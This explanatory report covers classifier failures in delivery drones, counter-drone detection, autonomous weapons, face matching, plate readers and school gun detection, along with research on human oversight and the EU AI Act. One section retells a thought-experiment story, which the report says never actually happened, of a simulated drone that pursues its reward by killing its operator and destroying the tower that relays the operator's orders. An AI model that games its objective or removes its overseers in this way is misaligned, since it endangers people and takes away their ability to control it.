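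Swerving takes less room than stopping. With the same acceleration, a drone needs 1.4 seconds to move 5 meters sideways, and it flies 42 meters forward in that time. Adding the delays gives 48 meters for an automatic swerve and 105 meters with an operator, if the operator is already watching the right screen.

### Why objects are hard to detect from the air

An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears about $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ depends on the lens and the sensor. For a camera that takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide with an 80-degree view, $f$ is about 2,400. Many systems shrink each picture before running the detector, so the last column is for pictures shrunk to 640 pixels wide.

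| Object | Distance | Pixels, full picture | Pixels, shrunken picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 100 m | 43 | 7 |
| Person, 0.5 m wide | 100 m | 12 | 2 |
| Cable, 1 cm thick | 100 m | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Cable, 1 cm thick | 10 m | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The cable is practically invisible at 100 meters, which is about the distance the delivery drone needs to stop. A cable's length can make it easier to find than a dot of the same width, but only if the cable stands out from the background.

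The full picture has about 39 times as many pixels as the small version. If the small version takes 0.03 seconds to process on the drone's computer, the full one could take more than a second, and the drone would fly 35 meters before the detector finished. A bigger computer would shorten the flight because it uses more power and adds weight. Designers can instead run the detector on a few enlarged parts of the picture, but then they have to decide which parts to use.

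Vibration and turning blur the picture. If the camera turns at 30 degrees a second and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, every point smears across about 13 pixels, slightly more than the width of the person in the table. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light. The steep viewing angle also causes distribution shift, because a person seen from directly above is mostly head and shoulders, and general photo collections contain few such views.

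Radio links also fail, because of distance, buildings or deliberate jamming. The drone must then follow an instruction its designers chose in advance, such as returning to base or landing. In an emergency, the MK30 switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to search for a clear landing spot, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon tests this with fog and blocked landing zones. The procedure may not work if the emergency began with a failure to recognize obstacles, because the drone needs to recognize them to land safely.

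### Delivery, inspection and police work

A delivery drone mostly follows a planned route and needs its detector to spot things the plan leaves out, such as a person in the yard. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, so it has to descend to the height of trees and wires at every address.

On an inspection flight, one classifier may look for cracks in a bridge or broken insulators on a power line. If it misses a crack, the hazard goes unreported but the drone's path doesn't change. Keeping clear of the structure is a separate task, and it isn't easy for a person to take over even when the drone flies slowly. With the delays above, an operator can stop a drone within 5 meters only if it flies at about 2 meters per second or less.

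Police drones sent to emergency calls can fail in both ways. The drone can hit something on the way, or the classifier can mislabel what the drone films on arrival. If the classifier labels a phone as a gun, officers may prepare for an armed suspect even though the drone is flying correctly.

### What caused Amazon's drone crashes?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying. Their records and press accounts cover these incidents with the MK30:

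| Date and place | What happened | Cause on record | Was a classifier at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Oregon test range | Two drones cut their engines in the air | Wrong altitude reading after a software update | No sign of it |
| February 2025, Oregon test range | Drone moved away from another drone and hit a cart | Failure to keep clear of an obstacle | Possibly |
| October 2025, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane | None given | Unknown |
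| November 2025, Texas | Drone clipped an internet cable | None given | Unknown |
| February 2026, Texas | Drone hit an apartment building | None given | Unknown |
| November 2026, Michigan | Drone hit a fiber-optic cable and a garage | Under investigation | Unknown |

In the December crashes, the first drone was 217 feet up and preparing to land when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet. According to Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, carried in Claims Journal, faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

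The software had to classify the drone as "flying" or "landed", but nothing in these records suggests that it used a neural network to do so. Its input was an incorrect distance measurement. An operator could have done little, because a fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance.

An older model, the MK27, also had two metal switches underneath that the ground pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's sources said that two of the three sensors had to agree before the drone registered as landed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, said it had found ways to replicate the switches, and later changed the software to use several sensor inputs.

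The accounts disagree about the weather, though both attribute the failure to the software update. Bloomberg described light rain and reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, while FLYING points out that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area.

In the February test, Amazon deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew a small drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the MK30's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle".

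This is the closest of the six to an officially recorded perception failure, but the finding does not identify which step of the loop failed. The detector may have missed the cart, or it may have found the cart and the planner may still have commanded a descent because it gave priority to the drone above. More training pictures of carts would fix only the first problem. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and its short report relies largely on Amazon's account.

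On October 1, 2025, Amazon's ground crew in Tolleson, Arizona, scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstruction. A construction crew raised a crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next rooftop scan wasn't due until around midday. At 9:49, a drone flew into the crane, according to NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the investigators' factual report.

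The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. According to the crane's operator, the top of the crane was at about 197 feet, and the drones hit it at an estimated 150 to 165 feet. The first drone's recorded data ends when it was about 200 feet up and about 150 feet west of the crane. At cruising speed, it was then 1.5 seconds from the crane, about the last moment at which the drone in the example above could swerve automatically. The report describes no avoiding maneuver up to that point.

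The factual report doesn't mention a classifier or whether the drone's sensors had registered the crane. The human check at 6:58 couldn't have found the crane, which went up half an hour later. A working obstacle detector should have found it in time, but the drone may not have been searching for fixed objects ahead, or may have detected the crane too late.

*Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025) records that a second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, nine minutes after the first. That is far longer than a person needs to react, and the crane operator knew about the first collision, but nobody stopped the second drone. The second drone's data shows a drop from 200 to 60 feet, which may have come before or after the impact. FLYING quotes a pilots' association that saw signs of a "systemic problem" in two drones hitting one obstacle. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon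 delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused its Arizona flights the next day and planned to resume them the day after that.

In Waco, Texas, a drone clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's yard, then made an emergency landing. The NTSB classed this as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, but the FAA did. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reported that another drone crashed into an apartment building near Dallas three months later.

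The Michigan drone had just delivered shampoo when it struck a cable. It lost a propeller, hit a garage and became entangled in power lines, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the FAA opened an investigation, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

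In both cable strikes, the drone descended safely at an address, then hit a cable while climbing back up. Speed is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the stopping distances above matter less than whether the sensors could detect a thin overhead cable. The detector missing the cables would fit the pixel calculation, but only the drones' logs could show whether that happened.

Amazon reports nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million flights would happen about twice a year. It would probably not occur in a test program of a few thousand flights.

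### Telling drones from birds at airports

Near an airport, the classifier is on the ground and has to detect drones. It usually confuses them with birds, which are about the same size and far more common. With the camera described above, a drone 30 centimeters wide covers less than one pixel when it is one kilometer away. A lens with 30 times the magnification makes the drone about 22 pixels wide but narrows the view to roughly 3 degrees, so radar or another sensor has to aim the camera.

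The base rate then causes the same trouble as it does for license plate readers. Suppose a system follows 2,000 birds a day and one drone a month. If it catches 90 percent of drones and mistakes only 0.5 percent of birds for drones, it will raise ten false alarms a day, or about 300 for each real drone. To get down to one false alarm a month, it could misclassify only one bird in 60,000. (Again, the figures are invented.)

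A single picture is unlikely to be enough to tell a drone from a bird, but the system can watch an object for several seconds. Birds flap and glide, while many drones hover or fly in straight lines. Radio receivers can also pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that flies itself may send none. The classifier then has to work without this clue, and there is no pilot who can be told to land.

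The right threshold depends on what an alert does. Ten false alarms a day are tolerable if each one only turns a camera toward the object, but if each one closes a runway, they would shut the airport down several times a day. A higher threshold would prevent that, but it might let a drone reach the approach path.

### Target recognition in war

A military drone without a radio link may be flying toward a target that a person has already chosen, or it may be choosing the target itself. Reports often don't distinguish between the two, and it is hard to find out afterwards which happened.

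In the best-known case, a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had attacked retreating fighters and supply convoys in 2020 with armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator (quoted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can circle before it strikes. According to KPBS (2021), it can fly manually or autonomously and is said to use machine learning and real-time image processing.

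The passage describes the weapon's capabilities without saying what it did in a particular attack. The word "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted drones carried out the strikes. The panel also wrote that the targets were "remotely engaged", which could mean that an operator was involved. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

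The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was responsible for monitoring an arms embargo, and its findings on the embargo were firmer. It lists the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had transferred in breach of it. This establishes that the drone was in Libya, but not how its users operated it or how often it recognized a target correctly.

A more specific claim about Ukraine became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a person taking part in the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially prohibits using AI in the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Flying without a constant live link has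 become fairly common there, but letting the drone select a human target would go further.

The claim may be true, but it comes from someone in the drone industry, who has an interest in making the technology look effective. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a link may leave no operator log or video, so outsiders can't easily check what it hit or who was responsible. Without those records, nobody can calculate the classifier's precision either. A developer can count explosions near enemy positions, but not the people or vehicles that the classifier misidentified.

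Even a detector that finds people with high accuracy can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a fighter from someone trying to surrender, if it labels them all "person". Separate categories would require training pictures that show the difference, which often isn't visible from the air.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

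No such simulation took place. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*, Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he added, though he considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the Air Force had run one.

The imaginary drone in the story identifies every missile site correctly, and the trouble comes from the goal its trainers set. That is a different problem from the ones described here. A classifier that only labels pictures has no plan to protect from interference. But a real drone can kill the wrong person if its detector mislabels a tractor as a tank, even if its controller follows every command.

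### Can a person veto the machine's choice in time?

Small Wars Journal gives the main argument for keeping a person in the decision. The law of war requires judgment about who is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and fast data processing can't replace that judgment. Responsibility is also easier to establish when a particular person approved the attack.

Supporters of more autonomy answer that waiting for a person slows the drone's response and exposes the drone to jamming. Small Wars Journal favors human control but accepts that this pressure is real, and expects some commanders to see removing the person as a practical necessity. It also warns that two automated forces could escalate a fight faster than anyone could calm it.

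An operator who waits for a clearer picture has less time to decide. At 30 meters per second, a drone 300 meters from a person is ten seconds away, but with the wide camera above, the person is only 4 pixels across. At 50 meters the person is 24 pixels across, and 1.7 seconds remain. Video and command delays would leave the operator 1.3 of those seconds, less than the reaction time assumed earlier. If one operator supervises ten drones that all find targets at once, even the ten-second window allows only about a second per drone.

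A zoom lens would give the operator a better picture earlier. A drone that can circle could also wait for an answer, though waiting would drain its battery and make it more likely to be shot down. The argument from speed is much stronger for defense against an incoming missile, which may allow only seconds for a decision, than for an attack on a parked vehicle, which may allow minutes.

If nobody answers, a drone that needs an operator's approval won't attack, but one that the operator can only veto will. The two arrangements look alike while the link works. Once the enemy jams the link, the first drone gives up its target and the second strikes whatever its classifier has picked out.

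## What happens when the classifier and a person disagree?

An alert on the ground usually leaves more time to check than a drone in flight does. Police in Roseville, California, used that time to reject more than 1,000 misread license plates without stopping any of the cars. Elsewhere, police have arrested people when a look at their car or bank records would have cleared them. At a school in Maryland, three officials correctly cancelled a gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

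### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, run Omnilert's gun-detection software on their security cameras. When the software flags an object, Omnilert's staff look at the picture and decide whether to pass the alert on. The school district's safety staff then either confirm the alert and call the police or cancel it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

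On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
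| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched Allen. He and three friends sued the company, the county and several officials in November 2026. They allege that officers ordered all four of them to their knees and handcuffed them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

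Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture, which on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after talking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

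The students' lawyers allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active (Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*), and a screenshot would not show that someone had since cancelled it.

Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Only a few were assigned to review it, but one call from a principal was enough to start an armed response. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 15 recipients makes one is $1 - 0.99^{15}$, or about 14 percent.

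The district responded with more training, which may lower each person's chance of a mistake. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received the original in-person training, because nobody supplied attendance records. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

The students' lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. This would help even when a recipient misses the cancellation message. At Kenwood, the school's officer called the precinct, so the check would also have to cover such calls.

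Omnilert's staff made the first human error when they looked at the picture and passed the alert on to the district. The lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. The company declined to release the image, which it said closely resembled a gun. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. According to the inspector general, the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag alone, had set off the alert.

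### Four wrong matches that police accepted

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent about five months in jail in 2025 over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she had never been. Facial recognition had matched her to surveillance video of a woman with a fake military ID. The investigating officer compared the match with her driver's license photo and social media accounts, and apparently did little else. Her bank records, which her lawyer requested only after her arrest, showed she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Fargo's police chief pointed out that prosecutors had also found enough evidence to charge her, but they relied on the same police investigation.

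Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail in 2021 over fraudulent bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents her, say the police ignored two pieces of evidence. Her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma, and one fraudulent check named a payee who had no connection to the robbed accounts and whom nobody investigated.

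The match reached the Maryland police indirectly. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. To them, a single computer match looked like an identification by a person, backed by an existing police investigation.

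In early 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. They held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury has a beard, and he said that the suspect on the security video had no facial hair, lighter skin and a bigger nose, and looked about ten years younger. He also offered proof that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that investigators had made their own visual assessment after the match (Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*).

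The software could suggest Choudhury only because the police had kept his photograph from an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021. He now worries that the new custody photograph will lead to more false matches.

Brandon Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup in Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024 when a plate reader linked it to a stolen tan Chevrolet Malibu. An officer stopped him at gunpoint and released a police dog, which mauled him, and he spent several hours in jail. His plate was JLL 7637, but the stolen car's was JLL 7362, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’* New York Beacon reports that the officer read the number to a dispatcher, who told him it was not the stolen car's.

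The Institute for Justice attributes the alert to a 7 misread as a 2. That mistake would turn Upchurch's plate into JLL 7632, which doesn't match the number a news report gave for the stolen car. Either the report swapped two digits or the camera made more than one mistake. The police department reprimanded the officer for failing to compare the plate with the alert, but found that his use of the dog followed its rules, according to WTOL, a local television station. Upchurch sued and later settled.

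In the three face cases, officers compared the pictures themselves. But a face matcher selects people who look like the suspect, so an officer who also sees a resemblance learns little. Evidence of where the person was at the time of the crime is much more useful, because the match did not depend on it.

A witness who agrees with a face match can add little evidence that it is correct. If police put the person a face recognition system picked in a photo lineup with people who look less like the suspect, the witness is likely to pick the same person. Yu and Wessler link at least seven wrongful arrests to this practice. After a settlement in one such case, Detroit barred its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup.

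Yu and Wessler list 14 people wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false face match. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was arrested. Another, Trevis Williams, was eight inches taller than the suspect. The list includes only publicly known cases and doesn't give the total number of searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

### How often do plate readers lead to wrongful stops?

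The Institute for Justice has a similar list for fixed plate readers, drawn from news reports and court records. Its article gives a count of at least 27 cases since 2018, and the list now has 37 entries. One entry is Roseville's audit of its alerts, in which no misread led to a stop. The institute thinks its count is too low because American police forces have no common register of such errors.

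About a third of the 27 cases began with a machine error. In the others, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. After an attempted carjacking in San Diego, police searched camera records by make and color for a red Alfa Romeo. They found a different one, which had been five miles away during the attempt, and arrested the three people in it. One of them spent nearly a month in jail.

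At least ten entries describe a stop after a misread plate, and at least eight of those mention police holding people at gunpoint. In one of these eight, police in Aurora, Colorado, detained a woman and four children. Reporters are more likely to cover a stop at gunpoint than a routine one, so this doesn't mean most misreads end that way.

Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly published its errors. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the traffic stops prompted by a plate alert. Officers had decided to make these stops, so whatever checks they used had not caught the errors. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

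Labelling each case as either a machine error or a human one also hides how the two combine. The institute lists the Toledo case as a misread, but the misread would have harmed nobody if the officer had looked at the plate.

### Roseville's checks

In Roseville, where most plate alerts were wrong, the Roseville Police Department requires several steps before a stop:

1. A dispatcher compares the camera's picture of the plate with the number on the list.
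2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers look for the car.
4. An officer reads the actual plate on the car.
5. The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher.
6. The department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation linked to the car.

The first step catches most misreads at a desk, and the second catches outdated list entries. The fourth adds a direct view of the plate, which the camera and the dispatcher did not have.

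The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. This doesn't prove that the chance is zero. If each misread has the same chance $p$ of causing a stop, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing none in 1,011 is $(1-p)^{1011}$. That falls to 5 percent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{1011} \approx 0.3\%$$

The true rate is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, or three stops per 1,000 misreads. But some cars were misread several times, and officers who know a car can easily dismiss its next alert. If every car had been misread six times, as one resident's was, the 1,011 misreads would involve only about 170 cars, and the upper limit would be about 1.8 percent of cars. The figures also come from the department, which has an interest in showing that its checks work.

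The checks take time, and a stolen car may be gone before they are finished. The department doesn't say how many of its 416 correct alerts led to a stop, so its figures show how well the procedure protects innocent drivers but not how many wanted cars get away because of it.

Toledo also expected its officers to check the plate, and a dispatcher reportedly told the officer about the mismatch. In Roseville, officers can't make the stop after a mismatch unless they have seen something else that justifies it, but a written rule like this prevents wrongful stops only if officers follow it.

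### Why two checks are not independent

A system causes a wrongful action when an alert is wrong and a reviewer accepts it. For any one alert, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{wrongful action}) = P(\text{wrong alert}) \times P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{wrong alert})$$

The last term is the chance that the reviewer accepts the alert given that the alert is wrong. People often replace it with the reviewer's average error rate, as if the reviewer's errors were independent of the classifier's. That makes the classifier and reviewer together look safer than they are, because the pictures that mislead a classifier tend to be hard for people too.

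In this invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 face matches from pictures of mixed quality:

| | Clear pictures | Blurred pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches to review | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong matches | 8 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| Reviewer's error rate on such pictures | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Wrong matches accepted | 0.2 | 16 | about 16 |

The reviewer accepts about 16 of the matcher's 48 wrong matches, or a third. Multiplying the overall error rates, 4.8 percent for the matcher and 9.6 percent for the reviewer, predicts only about five. The actual number is higher because 40 of the 48 wrong matches come from blurred pictures, where the reviewer is weakest.

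A second reviewer would help less than expected for the same reason. Nearly all the 16 remaining errors involve blurred images, so a second person with the same skills would accept about six of them, whereas multiplying all three average rates predicts fewer than one. Experiments on real people also find shared errors. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes a study in which people matched faces in pairs. Working together had some benefits, but the pairs' performance was limited by their better member or worse than independent errors would predict.

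How well people check alerts can matter more than how accurate the classifier is. In Roseville, 71 percent of alerts were misreads, but if at most 0.3 percent of misreads lead to a stop, 1,000 alerts result in at most about 2 wrongful stops. If a face matcher were wrong in only 1 percent of its alerts, but reviewers accepted a third of the wrong alerts, 1,000 alerts would result in about 3 wrongful stops.

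### How a machine's answer changes a person's

The example assumes that the reviewer judges each picture independently of the classifier. People who know the classifier's answer tend to follow it even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. If this bias led the reviewer to accept 60 percent of the wrong blurred matches instead of 40 percent, accepted errors would rise from 16 to 24.

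*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment on such disagreements. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person while an on-screen label showed an invented algorithm's answer. The label was right 60 percent of the time, wrong 20 percent, and read "unresolved" the other 20 percent. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the experimenters had told them to ignore it.

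A later experiment found that answers from a human partner had a similar influence. A second police reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted a match is therefore likely to lean toward accepting it too. Having each reviewer decide before seeing anyone else's answer would remove this influence, but blurred pictures would still be hard to judge.

A face recognition algorithm's decision influences people more when they have less information to judge by. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a stronger effect when masks covered part of the face. Time pressure also made people rely more on the algorithm. Police often have to judge poor stills from security cameras, and an operator with a long queue of alerts has little time for each one.

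People who saw advice based on a real matcher's scores were still more accurate than people who did not. Advice can be especially useful when false identities are rare, as they are at a border, because people who seldom see a mismatch tend to overlook the few that occur. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that a matcher helped with such cases but could also bias its users.

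People also reject correct advice. In experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people matched faces first on their own and then with the answers of a highly accurate face-matching algorithm on the screen. The answers made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They missed many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* studied 101 of these participants further to see whether their beliefs about the accuracy of people and algorithms were related to how well they used the advice.

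A reviewer can correct most of a matcher's errors and still introduce more than they correct. Suppose the matcher is right about 950 of 1,000 pairs. The reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct answers, or about 48. Total errors rise from 50 to 68. To break even, the reviewer could overrule at most about 3 percent of the correct answers.

A police force may still prefer the reviewer if most of the errors the reviewer corrects would have led to wrongful arrests, and most of the errors the reviewer introduces would only lose a lead. Many of these experiments measure total accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally.

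### When people ignore correct alerts

Frequent false or unimportant alerts can make people slow to react to a real one, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Before a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, the school district's alert system had often warned staff about "bailouts", in which people fleeing the police by car jump out and run. A state committee found that staff had come to respond to all alerts with less urgency, and that "many assumed that it was another bailout", according to Good Morning America.

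Those alerts did not come from a classifier. They concerned real events, but few of the events threatened a school. Fatigue was also only one of the problems. Many teachers did not receive the alerts reliably because, for example, the wi-fi was poor or their phones were off or not with them.

Gun-detection software can produce the same pattern. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts the district received between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, that is 400 alerts to the district and fewer than four calls. Matthews notes that the rest weren't all false alarms, since some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. School staff could still learn from experience that an alert almost never means danger.

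Doubting an alert can also be reasonable. Suppose one alert in 100 shows a real gun, and a reviewer gets an unclear picture that is ten times as likely if there is a gun as if there isn't. The picture raises the odds of a gun from 1:99 to 10:99, which is still a probability of only about 9 percent. A reviewer who dismisses every picture like this will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss a real gun the other time.

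Raising the threshold would reduce alerts, but the software might then miss more guns. Omnilert faces a separate lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, when its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

Raptor, the company behind Uvalde's system, planned to give bailout alerts a distinct notification so that staff could tell them apart from other emergencies. Sending each unconfirmed alert to fewer people would also reduce fatigue, and would have made the mistake at Kenwood less likely. But an alert sent to only two people may go unanswered when both are away.

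### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Many policies on government algorithms, and some laws covered in the next section, rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, studied 41 such policies. Many restricted fully automated decisions or called for human discretion, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

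Green objects that the evidence suggests people are often bad at supervising algorithms. If so, requiring a reviewer may do harm, because officials can use the reviewer to justify adopting a system they would otherwise consider too unreliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites Green's work for the warning that such arrangements can create an "illusion of control". Green proposes that institutions take more responsibility and gather evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

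In line with this argument, the Home Office defends its biased face matcher by saying that trained officers review every result. Thames Valley Police defended Choudhury's arrest in much the same way, although the officers' review had not prevented it.

Oversight can also shift blame to the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* mentions the concern that reviewers become scapegoats for failures that designers or organizations caused. In Toledo, the officer deserved a reprimand for skipping a required check, but punishing him did not fix the misreads.

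One reply to Green is that human oversight works for some tasks. Rereading a plate is easy and the answer is usually clear, so Roseville's officers could reliably reject misreads. Deciding whether two blurred pictures show the same stranger is hard even for a careful person. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on human review for face matches than for plates.

Removing the reviewer could also make matters worse. If every Omnilert alert in Baltimore County had gone straight to the police, officers would have responded to thousands of alerts, almost none of which needed police. Green could answer that a district with so few useful alerts should first ask whether to use the system at all. County officials say the system has captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but they have not published enough detail for anyone to weigh those cases against the harm.

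Others accept much of Green's criticism but want to repair oversight instead of relying on it less. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice make an independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, expertise and authority, and whether their organization protects them when they disagree with the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls for clear roles and regular monitoring, though it acknowledges that effective oversight is hard to define.

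It is fairly easy to measure how often reviewers accept wrong alerts from a camera system. A supervisor could slip 100 alerts known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue, block those alerts from going further, and count how many the reviewers accept. If they accept ten, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. Adding alerts known to be correct would show how often reviewers reject good ones.

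The reviewers at Kenwood would have passed such a test, since they cancelled the alert correctly. To find the fault, the district would have needed a drill that continued after the cancellation and checked whether the principal, the school's officer and the precinct all knew about it.

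## Do general AI laws cover these systems?

Legislators usually write general AI laws with products like hiring software or chatbots in mind. They may not foresee a camera that keeps misreading the 9 on one driver's license plate as an 8, or a school gun alert that brings the police after staff have cancelled it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusually detailed. It covers many of the technical failures, and mentions adversarial examples, poisoned training data and automation bias by name. But the duties that deal with these failures apply only to certain uses, which don't include reading license plates, catching drivers without seat belts or detecting guns.

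The Act governs systems sold or used in the EU, so it doesn't apply to the plate readers in Roseville, the gun detector in Baltimore County or the face matcher in Essex. It can still show how a general law would treat similar systems.

### What makes a system high-risk?

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems and places few requirements on most others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside check before sale. Or it can be intended for one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

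The European Commission calls the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act exhaustive. A system that harms people is therefore not high-risk under Annex III unless its intended use is listed there. Human review doesn't change the classification, so a face matcher whose intended use is listed is still high-risk even if an officer checks every match.

Listed systems are exempt if they pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The vendor decides whether its product qualifies, but must document its reasons before sale and register the system, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

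### Do the duties match the failures?

Several of the duties on high-risk systems correspond closely to problems described in earlier sections:

| Failure | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Training images differ from those the system meets in use | Training data must suit the place and setting of use (Article 10) |
| Accuracy falls after installation | The system must perform consistently throughout its life (Article 15) |
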